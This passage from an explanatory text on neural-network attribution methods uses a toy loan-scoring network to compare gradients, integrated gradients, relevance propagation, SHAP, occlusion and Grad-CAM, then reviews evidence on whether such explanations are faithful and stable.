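For the applicant at (5, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), income is below €40,000 for the first 80 per cent of the line, where its slope is 1, and above €40,000 for the rest, where its slope is 3. The average slope is 1.4, so income gets 5 × 1.4 = 7. Debt gets −1, and the total is 6, which is the score. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. This property is called completeness, and it can be used to check the arithmetic. If the total is off, the computer needs to use more points along the line.

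For the applicant at (3, 2), the whole line lies in the region where the formula is income minus debt. Integrated gradients therefore gives (3, −2), the same as gradient times input.

The path does not have to be a straight line. If we first raise income from 0 to 3 and then debt from 0 to 2, the attributions are again 3 for income and −2 for debt. If we raise debt first, the score stays at 0 until income exceeds debt, and the attributions are 1 for income and 0 for debt. Both paths satisfy completeness. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) explores other paths and notes that they keep all the main properties of the straight line except possibly symmetry, which requires that two inputs with the same role and the same values get equal attributions.

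Sundararajan and colleagues had argued that the straight line is the only path that satisfies symmetry. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It uses different sets of axioms to single out the method. The straight line is therefore a reasonable convention, but someone who wants other properties can reasonably choose another path. Integrated gradients also doesn't solve the problem of flat regions in every case. For the refused applicant at (2, 3), the score is 0 all the way from (0, 0), so integrated gradients gives (0, 0), just as the gradient did.

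### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, starts with the score and works backwards. Each unit divides its share of the score, its "relevance", among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

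R(i←k) = R_k · a_i·w_ik / Σ_h a_h·w_hk

Here a_i is the output of unit i and w_ik is the weight of the connection from unit i to unit k. The total relevance is the same in every layer.

At (3, 2), the whole score of 1 comes from the unit ReLU(x1 − x2), so that unit gets a relevance of 1 and the other unit gets 0. Income contributes 3 to the active unit and debt contributes −2, for a total of 1. Income's share is therefore 3/1 and debt's is −2/1, which gives (3, −2) again.

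Ancona and colleagues explain the match with gradient times input. They prove that a common version of relevance propagation equals gradient times input if the network uses only ReLU units. In that version the biases absorb part of the relevance, so the applicant at (5, 1) gets (15, −1). The formula above ignores biases and gives (7, −1). Both versions are relevance propagation, because Bach and colleagues defined it as a set of constraints that more than one algorithm can satisfy.

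DeepLIFT, the method in the ventilator study by McDermid and colleagues, also works backwards, but passes on differences from a reference input. Sundararajan and colleagues object that both methods can explain the same decisions differently if an engineer wires the network differently. They give two networks as an example:

ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

These two networks produce the same output for every input. For the input (3, 1) and a reference of (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the network on the left and (2, −1) for the one on the right. Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. A researcher who wants to describe a network's internal steps might accept DeepLIFT's differing scores, but a bank would struggle to justify giving two explanations of one lending policy. The discrepancy also complicates the ventilator study, where some of the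 difference between the two networks' scores could come from their internal structure.

### Taking an input away

Occlusion replaces one input with a baseline value and records how much the output drops. For the applicant at (3, 2) and a baseline of zero, the calculations are:

Income: f(3, 2) − f(0, 2) = 1 − 0 = 1

Debt: f(3, 2) − f(3, 0) = 1 − 3 = −2

By this measure, debt mattered more than income. The two numbers add up to −1, not to the score of 1, because occlusion measures the effect of each figure while the other stays in place, rather than dividing the score between them.

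The Shapley value does divide it up. Lloyd Shapley, a game theorist, devised it in 1953 to share the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Members join one at a time, each gets credit for what their arrival adds, and the final share is the average over all possible orders of arrival. In an explanation the inputs are the members and the score is the proceeds. With a baseline of (0, 0), there are two orders to consider:

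| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | f(3, 0) − f(0, 0) = 3 | f(3, 2) − f(3, 0) = −2 |
| Debt, then income | f(3, 2) − f(0, 2) = 1 | f(0, 2) − f(0, 0) = 0 |
| Average | 2 | −1 |

The general formula for input i is:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i. v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values, and n is the number of inputs. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

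Shapley proved that this is the only way to satisfy four axioms. The shares must add up to the total (efficiency), a member who never changes anything must get zero (dummy), members who always contribute equally must get equal shares (symmetry), and the shares for a sum of two games must be the sum of the shares (linearity). Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this result and claimed that three slightly different properties also guarantee uniqueness. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, showed that they don't, because a method that always adds the inputs in one fixed order has all three properties too. With income always first, that method would give our applicant (3, −2).

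The guarantee from the four axioms applies only to members who are either in or out of a venture, whereas income can take any value between zero and €30,000. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that infinitely many methods satisfy all four axioms for inputs like income. Integrated gradients is one of them, so the axioms don't determine whether (3, −2) or (2, −1) is right.

### Did income or debt matter more?

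| Method, with a baseline of (0, 0) where it needs one | Income | Debt | What the explainer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | Slopes from inside the network |
| Gradient times input | 3 | −2 | Slopes from inside the network |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | −2 | Slopes from inside the network |
| Relevance propagation | 3 | −2 | Weights and the output of every unit |
| Occlusion | 1 | −2 | Only the ability to submit inputs and see scores |
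| Shapley | 2 | −1 | Only the ability to submit inputs and see scores |

All these numbers are exact, but they differ because each method measures something different. The gradient shows the effect of one more euro, which is equally large for income and debt. Occlusion shows how much the debt lowered this applicant's score, which would have been 3 without it. Integrated gradients adds up the changes in the score as income and debt grow in proportion. Income exceeds debt throughout, so every euro of debt lowers the score. The Shapley calculation averages over the orders in which income and debt can be added. When debt is added first, the score is already 0 and can't fall further, so debt has no effect in that order and its average effect is only −1.

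The methods disagree here because income and debt interact, with debt lowering the score only while it is smaller than income. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compare, which include all of these except the plain gradient and Shapley values, always agree if the model is linear. A linear model has no interactions, but when inputs do interact, a single number per input can't fully describe their effects, and somebody must decide how to divide the joint effect. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that a preference between their method and Shapley's "seems somewhat subjective".

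The access a method needs, shown in the last column of the table, determines who can produce an explanation. A lender that buys its scores from a credit agency can use occlusion or Shapley values if the agency lets it submit altered applications. For the other methods, the agency must give it access to the network itself. Methods that only query a model also work on tree ensembles, which probably helps explain why SHAP is so common in finance.

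### Choosing the baseline

So far the baseline has been somebody with no income and no debt. A refused applicant would more naturally ask why someone else got the loan. Take an approved applicant at (5, 1), who scored 6, as the baseline. Replacing the approved applicant's figures with our applicant's gives these Shapley values:

Income: ½ · [(f(3, 1) − f(5, 1)) + (f(3, 2) − f(5, 2))] = ½ · [(2 − 6) + (1 − 5)] = −4

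Debt: ½ · [(f(5, 2) − f(5, 1)) + (f(3, 2) − f(3, 1))] = ½ · [(5 − 6) + (1 − 2)] = −1

Changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (5, 1) turns income from a point in the applicant's favour into the main reason for the refusal, even though the network and the applicant are the same. With (0, 0), the attributions explain why the score was 1 instead of 0, and having an income helped. With (5, 1), they explain why it was 1 instead of 6, and having an income €20,000 lower than the baseline applicant's hurt. Integrated gradients and occlusion also give (−4, −1) for the second baseline, because income and debt don't interact between these two applicants. In this example the choice of baseline matters more than the choice among those three methods.

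Someone who wants a particular explanation can often find a baseline that produces it. An applicant with the same income and no debt, at (3, 0), gets the loan with a score of 3. Compared with this person, our applicant gets 0 for income and −2 for debt, so debt appears to be the only reason for the refusal. An applicant at (4, 2) also gets the loan. Compared with that person, our applicant gets −1 for income and 0 for debt, so income appears to be the only reason. Completeness holds in both cases, so checking it does not reveal that the choice of baseline changed the explanation.

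The commentary to Regulation B leaves lenders a similar choice of comparison group. A lender with a neural network can use attributions in place of the points on a scorecard, but the main reason for a denial still depends on that choice. In the earlier example, people who just passed had an average income of 3.2 and an average debt of 1. Shapley values against that baseline are −0.2 for income and −1 for debt, so debt is the main reason. The averages for all applicants were 3.8 and 1.9, which give Shapley values of −0.8 for income and −0.1 for debt, so income becomes the main reason.

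Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, found a milder version of this in real lending data. They trained a tree ensemble with five features on loans from the company Lending Club and examined a high-income borrower whom the model would refuse, with a predicted default risk of 0.28. When they compared this borrower with all applicants, the number of recently opened accounts added 0.10 to the predicted risk, while credit score, income and the ratio of debt to income added practically nothing. When they compared the borrower with accepted applicants only, recent accounts still came first at 0.11, but the other three features added 0.02 to 0.03 each. Someone who saw only the first comparison would think that these three had played no part.

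Advice on baselines varies with the purpose. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an input that contains no information and scores close to zero, which works better for images than for data about people. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a refused applicant may be better served by a baseline that shares the features they can't change, such as their age, so that the explanation covers only things they can act on. That is sensible if the applicant wants to know what to change, but risky if they want to contest the decision. A feature that has the same value in the baseline gets an attribution of zero, so if the network had marked the applicant down for their age, this explanation wouldn't show it. Merrick and Taly want the person who receives the explanation to choose the comparison. That person should at least know which comparison the lender used, because the attributions mean little without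 it.

### SHAP with many baselines

SHAP software usually compares an applicant with a set of people, often a sample of the training data. In its most common form, the result is the average of the attributions from comparing the applicant with each person in the set, as Merrick and Taly prove. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes such values as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the average output.

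An average attribution can hide large effects in individual comparisons. Suppose that two thirds of the comparison set are at (0, 0) and one third at (5, 1). Income gets (2 + 2 − 4)/3 = 0 and debt gets −1. Income seems irrelevant, although it matters more than debt in every comparison. The average score is 2, which nobody in the set has. Merrick and Taly saw the same thing in a model of bicycle rentals. The hour of the day had a tiny average attribution, but it was the most important feature in over 60 per cent of the individual comparisons.

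They also found that attributions estimated from small samples can be badly wrong. With 100 comparison cases, the hour's attribution was −10 (95 per cent confidence interval −36 to 15). With all the test data, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1.

*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways to fill in the inputs that have not yet "arrived": draw values at random, draw values that fit the inputs already present, or generate them from a model of what causes what. Merrick and Taly show why the choice matters with an imaginary firm that hires movers. Its model gives men a score of 1 and women 0, regardless of how well they lift. In the firm's data, 90 per cent of applicants are men, and all the good lifters are men.

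For a man who lifts well, filling the gaps with values that fit the known inputs gives 0.05 to sex and 0.05 to lifting. Lifting gets half the credit because anyone who knows that an applicant lifts well can work out that he is a man and will score 1. Filling the gaps regardless of the known inputs gives 0.10 to sex and 0 to lifting. Only this second result is useful for judging whether the firm discriminates. However, this method makes the computer score combinations that never occur in the data, such as women who lift well, and a real network's output for them may be arbitrary.

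Papers still differ over which version is normal. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the version that respects the known inputs standard. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) works with the version that ignores them and calls it widely used. A loan officer who sees "SHAP value" on a screen can't tell which version it is without checking the software's settings.

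Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because the computer must score every combination of present and absent inputs. Two inputs have 4 combinations and twenty have over a million, so software samples some of the orders or combinations instead. KernelSHAP, for example, estimates the values by fitting a linear model to the sampled combinations. Deep SHAP, a faster version for neural networks, applies the calculation layer by layer, and Sundararajan and Najmi show that its results then depend on how the network is wired. If a network multiplies three inputs that all equal 1, and the baseline is zero, each input should get a third of the credit, but Deep SHAP gives half to whichever input the network multiplies in last.

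### Pictures

Smilkov and colleagues point out that if a heatmap is multiplied by pixel values and black is zero, it will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly. Integrated gradients has the same problem when the baseline is a black image, the usual choice for image classifiers, because black pixels don't differ from the baseline.

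The method can still be informative. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The attributions concentrated on apparent lesions, positive around the edges and negative inside, so the researchers concluded that the network uses the boundaries of lesions. A doctor could compare this with how specialists read the same photograph.

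For occlusion, the software slides a grey square across the picture and records how the score changes. The result depends on the size of the square. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, the method picked out the main subject only when the square was large, probably because a small one leaves enough of an object visible for the network to recognise it. The method is slow because every position of the square requires another run of the network.

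Grad-CAM is specific to convolutional networks, a common type of image network. Their layers contain feature maps, grids that record where in the picture the network has found a particular pattern. Ras and colleagues describe the steps. The software takes the last set of feature maps and calculates how strongly the score y for a class, such as "cat", responds to each map A_k, averaged over the map's m × n positions:

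α_k = (1/mn) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y/∂A_k,ij

It then adds up the maps with these weights and removes negative values:

heatmap = ReLU(Σ_k α_k · A_k)

Suppose one map responds to ears and has a weight of 2 for "cat", and another responds to wheels and has a weight of −1. A spot where the ear map is 3 and the wheel map is 1 gets 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. A spot where the ear map is 0 and the wheel map is 4 gets −4, which the ReLU turns into 0. Grad-CAM therefore shows only evidence for a class. The last maps are much coarser than the picture, so the software enlarges the result, which marks a rough area instead of exact pixels.

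### Text and language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one by a long list of numbers called an embedding. Gradient methods give an attribution to every number in the embedding, and adding these up gives one attribution per token. Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. This baseline doesn't correspond to any word, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies relevance propagation to text classifiers. The method can show which words counted for or against a category.

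Such attributions can show that a network relies on irrelevant words. Sundararajan and colleagues examined a network that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. It relied on "how many" to predict a number, which is reasonable, but it also used the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

The equivalent of occlusion for text is deleting a word and seeing what changes. Deleting words one at a time can miss a reason that appears twice in the text, because the other mention is still there. Ras and colleagues describe a variant that looks for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision.

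A large language model writes its answer one token at a time, so it makes hundreds of predictions instead of one. Each prediction can be explained with the method that Sundararajan and colleagues applied to a translation system in 2017. They attributed the probability of each output token to the tokens of the original sentence, and the German "Morgen" traced back mostly to "morning". They needed 100 to 1,000 points on the line because the network was so far from linear. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token answer, the same procedure produces 200,000 attributions to the prompt alone. The explainer can get a readable list by attributing the probability of the answer as a whole.

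Suppose a bank gives a language model a ten-paragraph loan file and asks for a recommendation. If the bank treats each paragraph as one input that it can include or leave out, there are 1,024 combinations, few enough to calculate exact Shapley values. The bank needs only the probability of "refuse" for each combination, so it can do this without access to the model's internals, even if another company runs the model, as long as that company reports probabilities. If the company reports only text, the bank has to submit each combination repeatedly and count the refusals.

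When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, everything it writes becomes part of the input for the next token. The attribution for "refuse" may then fall mainly on the model's own previous sentence, such as "the debt is too high for this income". The bank would have to attribute that sentence in turn to find out which figures in the file it came from.

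## Do sensitivity scores describe what the network did?

Anyone can check an attribution for the example bank's network against the formula, but nobody knows the correct attribution for an image classifier with millions of weights. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), anyone who knew it would not need to estimate it. Researchers therefore test attributions indirectly. They scramble the network and see whether the attribution changes, delete the inputs with the highest scores and see whether the output changes, or train a network to rely on a planted cue and see whether the cue gets a high score.

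### Scrambling the network

If a heatmap reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on several image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared the resulting heatmaps with those from properly trained networks.

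The plain gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed a lot when the researchers randomised the network's layers. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that drops negative values on the way back through each ReLU unit, produced heatmaps that did not change however many layers the researchers randomised. These heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines without a network.

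After several rounds of randomisation, a person could still make out the bird in the integrated gradients heatmap, but the positive and negative values no longer matched the original ones. The outline survives because, with a black baseline, the method multiplies the gradients by the input. Black pixels therefore score zero whatever the weights are, so a white digit on a black background always shows. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, confirmed that multiplying by the input has this effect, but found that the conclusions about images did not carry over directly to text.

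Two replies questioned the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task could produce the failures. When a picture contains only a digit, a trained and an untrained network may both respond mainly to the digit, so a good method would give similar heatmaps for both. They built tasks in which the heatmaps ought to differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the other networks, so it passed the test.

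Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise does extremely well on the randomisation test, because two patches of random noise hardly resemble each other. They pointed out that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output before or after randomisation, so an accurate heatmap should leave it blank both times. When they tested the methods by covering parts of the image instead, Guided Backprop and several versions of relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients, although Guided Backprop had done worse than both on the randomisation test.

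The test is still useful as a warning, because a heatmap that is the same for a trained network and a random one can't help anyone debug the trained one. But a big change in the heatmap is weak evidence that a method is faithful, and researchers still use it to support that claim. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces a new image network and treats the low similarity between heatmaps before and after randomisation as a sign that its heatmaps are faithful to the network.

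### Deleting the inputs that scored highest

In a deletion test, software blanks out the pixels with the highest attributions first and records how quickly the network's score falls. An insertion test starts from a blank image and adds those pixels first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two similar measures. "Comprehensiveness" is the drop in the output after removing the top features, and "sufficiency" is the drop after keeping only those.

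A steep fall might mean that the attribution found the pixels that mattered, or that the network was not trained on pictures full of grey holes. Hooker and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50, a common image network, which classified 76.68 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. When they blanked out 90 per cent of the pixels at random, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on images with the same damage reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the fall came from the unfamiliarity of the images rather than the loss of information.

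Hooker and colleagues' solution, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), deletes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image and trains new networks on the result. A good attribution method should make accuracy fall further than random deletion does. They applied 18 ways of scoring pixels to three collections of photographs and trained five networks on each modified dataset. Gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than random deletion, and often worse, and ordinary SmoothGrad did no better either. Two SmoothGrad variants, one that squares the noisy gradients before averaging them and one that takes their variance, did far better.

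*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) repeats the result for integrated gradients on another dataset, where accuracy did not drop until 70 per cent of the pixels were gone. These results are weaker evidence against the method than they seem, because the attributions describe the original network and the test measures the accuracy of a retrained one. Suppose a bank's data contain both monthly and annual income, and its network uses only the annual figure. An accurate attribution would rank annual income first. If the bank deletes that column and retrains, the new network can use monthly income and perform just as well, so the accurate attribution fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this problem, and tested several levels of deletion partly because of it.

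The shape of the deleted area can also leak information about the image. If software blanks out exactly the pixels that make up a bird, the blank is bird-shaped, and a retrained network can learn to recognise it. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) credits a later test, ROAD, which fills in the deleted pixels instead of retraining the network, with demonstrating this kind of leak. The leak may explain how a method can do worse than random deletion, which leaves no shape to recognise.

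Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, which they revised in 2026, found another effect of shape. They compared deleting scattered random pixels with deleting one random rectangle of the same total area. Neither uses any information about the network, but on photographs of birds the retrained networks had very different accuracy:

| Share of image deleted | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
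|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A method can therefore get a better result by producing smoother heatmaps. Song and colleagues blurred existing heatmaps, which can't add information about the network, and the results improved in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and 78 of 81 on ROAD, though some gains were small. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two successful variants tended to delete whole objects, so some of that success may also be due to the shape of the deleted regions.

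Without retraining, the result depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images. The ranking of the methods changed depending on whether the replacement was black, noise, a local average or something else. They found the same instability in a vision transformer, a newer type of image network.

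They also proved that the problem exists for linear models, where the reason is easy to see. In the formula 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 10, replacing a with zero lowers the output by 3 and replacing b with zero lowers it by 10, so gradient times input correctly ranks b higher for this kind of deletion. Adding the same small amount of noise to each input changes the output three times as much through a, so the plain gradient correctly ranks a higher when deletion means adding noise.

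Insertion tests gave a more stable ranking, but Picard and colleagues doubt that this makes them more reliable. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from the stage when the images were least like the training data.

Recent papers still use these tests, but more carefully. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) ranks methods by their insertion score minus their deletion score, and uses two kinds of replacement because the choice of replacement is known to affect the results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that several common measures of faithfulness are not equivalent. One of them checks whether the attributions add up to the change in output, a test that integrated gradients passes by design.

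For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5 per cent of the tokens at a time and records how often the predicted class flips. It counts flips rather than changes in probability to make the evaluation more robust. It adds that a test based on changes in probability should in theory favour Value Zeroing, which calculates its attributions by setting features to zero and measuring that same change. As with the linear formula, a method tends to do well if it removes inputs in the same way as the test.

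Even on a fair test, a high score concerns only the network's output. According to *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), a high insertion score shows that the pixels kept are enough to produce a confident prediction in that particular sequence of images. The network may use different internal computations to reach the prediction when it is given the whole image.

### Tiny changes to the input

Two pictures that look identical to a person can get very different heatmaps. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly and shifted each pixel value randomly up or down by 8, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 255. The predicted label stayed the same, but on average, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000. This was true for gradients, integrated gradients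 and DeepLIFT. The overall shape of the heatmaps changed much less.

Deliberate changes to an image distorted the sensitivity scores more than random ones. Ghorbani and colleagues altered a photograph of a lorry so that the centre of the sensitivity map moved to a cloud above it, while the network still correctly predicted a lorry. Of the methods tested, integrated gradients was the hardest to manipulate in this way.

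They said that none of this proves the methods wrong, and the example bank shows why. An applicant with an income of €39,900 and a debt of €10,000 has a gradient of (1, −1). With €200 more income, the gradient is (3, −1), because the second unit has switched on. The bank approves both applications, and both gradients are exact. The integrated gradients scores hardly change, from (3.99, −1) to (4.03, −1), because the method averages over the whole line from the baseline. A gradient can therefore be faithful but still a bad basis for advice, because it may no longer hold after a trivial change in the applicant's figures.

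### Running SHAP twice

SHAP can give different explanations for the same applicant and network, because each run can compare the applicant with a different sample of people. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* on credit, income and diabetes data, using samples of 100 people and five runs for each case.

The worst results came from Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers with ten features each. For a neural network designed for tabular data, the most important feature differed in 42.9 per cent of pairs of runs. A method that chooses more representative samples reduced this to 32.0 per cent. If a lender gave the top feature as the main reason in a refusal letter, a second run could easily produce a different reason for the same applicant.

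The top feature was much more stable on two smaller datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, where it kept first place in 96 to 97 per cent of runs. The rest of the list still varied between runs. In one example from German Credit, two explanations of the same high-confidence refusal shared none of their top three features.

The SHAP values changed only slightly. Several features often have nearly equal values, so a small change can reorder them. A lender would miss the reordering if it checked only whether the values were similar, or if it assumed that confident predictions have stable explanations.

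Some remedies make the explanations repeatable without making them more accurate. Fixing the random seed, for example, would only hide the variation. Summarising the training data as a few typical people and using those every time greatly reduced the variation between runs, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset the top three features often differed from those that SHAP produced with the full training data.

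Larger samples are a better remedy, and Hwang and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations became more stable as the sample grew from 100 to 1,000. Explaining 9,000 borrowers with samples of 100 took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per borrower, so a bank that has to explain a single refusal has time for a much larger sample or several runs.

Attributions also change when a bank retrains its network. On the smaller datasets, retraining usually changed them more than rerunning SHAP did. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Leventi et al., 2026) describes earlier evidence that both SHAP and integrated gradients vary with the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Two equally accurate networks can rely on different features, in which case faithful attributions should differ, so this variation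 need not be an error. But it does mean that an attribution describes one particular network and is poor evidence of what makes borrowers risky in general.

### Planting a cue

Researchers can get closest to a known right answer by building it into the network. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, altered training images so that an irrelevant cue identified one of the classes. For example, they added a hospital tag to every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. The other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background, and the other images were knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

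To confirm that a network relied on the tag, the researchers added it to images of other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the tag's class. They compared networks where this happened more than 85 per cent of the time with normal networks where it happened less than 10 per cent of the time.

When the tag was in the picture, the heatmaps usually highlighted it. On a scale where 1 means identical, the heatmaps for hand X-rays had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. Guided Backprop scored highest. Every method was much worse at revealing the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

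The heatmaps also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. For the normal networks, the similarity to the ideal "tag only" heatmap was 0.46 to 0.61 on hand X-rays and 0.73 to 0.81 on dogs. Guided Backprop again had the highest similarity on both. That makes sense if it works partly as an edge detector, since a printed tag has sharp edges whether or not the network uses it. So an engineer who sees a bright tag in a heatmap can't conclude that the network relies on the tag.

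Adebayo and colleagues focused mainly on engineers who don't suspect a tag and only look at images without one. They compared heatmaps of such images from normal and tag-reliant networks, and concluded that the methods could not reliably reveal the reliance on the tag. Their numbers can be read more generously, because the heatmaps did differ between the two networks. For three of the four methods, their similarity on hand X-rays was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure and argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues. However, an engineer rarely has a normal network for comparison, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

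In a study with 200 participants, people who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps did not clearly reject the faulty networks, even after the researchers had warned them about possible cues. Adebayo and colleagues point to a similar experiment on text by Bastings and colleagues, in which how well each method worked depended on the task and the type of cue.

### Using the scores

Attributions work best for following up a suspicion about something visible. Adebayo and colleagues advise engineers to choose inputs that contain the suspected cue and to compute the attributions for the class that the cue would favour. Because of the false alarms, an engineer should then change the cue directly, as the researchers did when they added tags to other images. Attributions can help a bank decide what to test first, but if it suspects that its network relies on postcodes, it gets stronger evidence by swapping the postcodes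 in a thousand applications and counting how many decisions change.

Sensitivity scores are much less useful for showing that a network doesn't use a feature. A feature the network uses can still get a low score because the output is nearly flat around that applicant's data, because the baseline has the same value for that feature, or because the cue, such as blur, is spread over the whole picture. The order of two features also means little unless the gap between their scores is larger than the variation between runs.

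In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) similarly accept that these tools are useful for debugging, but object to presenting them as explanations of a decision. Günther and colleagues also think the weaknesses may matter little for debugging and exploring data, but a great deal in legal settings. For legal settings, they prove that some of the limits are unavoidable for sufficiently complex models.

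An explanation needs more justification the further its wording goes beyond the calculation. The example bank can tell the applicant at (3, 2) that the score would have been 3 with no debt, because it can enter those figures and read off the result. To defend the broader claim that "debt was the main reason", the bank would have to say which method it used and whom it compared the applicant with.

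## What can training examples reveal about a decision?

A lender can also explain a refusal by pointing to past borrowers. It might tell the applicant, "You resemble these ten borrowers, and seven of them defaulted," or "If we had trained the network without these ten records, it would have approved your loan." The first explanation relies on similarity and the second on influence, which is how much an output would change if someone removed or reweighted a training example.

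A past case can be similar to the current one without having influenced the decision. If a bank set a borrower's record aside for testing and never trained its model on it, that record can match an applicant's exactly and still have no influence. Claims of similarity and claims of influence both come with a list of past cases, so people can easily mistake one for the other.

### Similar cases

The usual way to find similar cases is to search for nearest neighbours, the training examples closest to the applicant. Distances between raw inputs can mislead, particularly for pictures, because shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes almost every pixel value. Software can instead measure distances between internal representations, the outputs of one of the network's later layers.

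The example bank's network has a single hidden layer with two units, ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x1 − 4). It represents the applicant at (3, 2) internally as (1, 0). A past borrower at (2, 1) has the same representation, so the distance between them is zero, although their incomes and debts each differ by €10,000. A borrower at (3, 1.9) differs from the applicant by only €1,000 of debt but is further away, at (1.1, 0). These distances correctly reflect how the network scores people in this range, which is only by the gap between income and debt. A list of neighbours does not show why they are close, so the applicant would have to work that out alone.

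A short list of typical cases can also summarise a whole dataset. MMD-critic, which Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo introduced in 2016, picks such cases, called prototypes, by making a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy as small as possible:

MMD² = mean k(data, data) − 2 · mean k(data, prototypes) + mean k(prototypes, prototypes)

Here k measures how similar two cases are. The middle term favours prototypes that resemble many cases, and the last term penalises prototypes that resemble each other. MMD-critic then picks "criticisms", cases that the prototypes represent badly. If most of a bank's borrowers are employees with modest debts and a few are farmers with large ones, the prototypes will mostly be employees and the criticisms will include farmers. These examples describe the bank's data but not its network, unless the analyst calculates k from the network's internal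 representations.

### Networks that compare pictures with prototypes

Most networks don't look up past cases when they decide, so a list of neighbours is a post-hoc explanation. ProtoPNet, an image classifier that Chaofan Chen, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues introduced in 2019, makes the comparison part of the decision. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, describe how it works. A convolutional network turns the picture into a grid of internal representations, one for each area. ProtoPNet measures the distance d between each area and each of its prototypes, which it has learned during training, and converts the distance into a similarity score:

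s = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

With a small constant such as ε = 0.0001, a distance of 1 gives a score of 0.7 and a distance of 0.01 gives 4.6. For each prototype, the network keeps the highest score anywhere in the picture, and a final layer combines these scores to choose a class. As the last step of training, the software replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a training image of the same class. The software can then show which part of a new picture matched which part of a training image.

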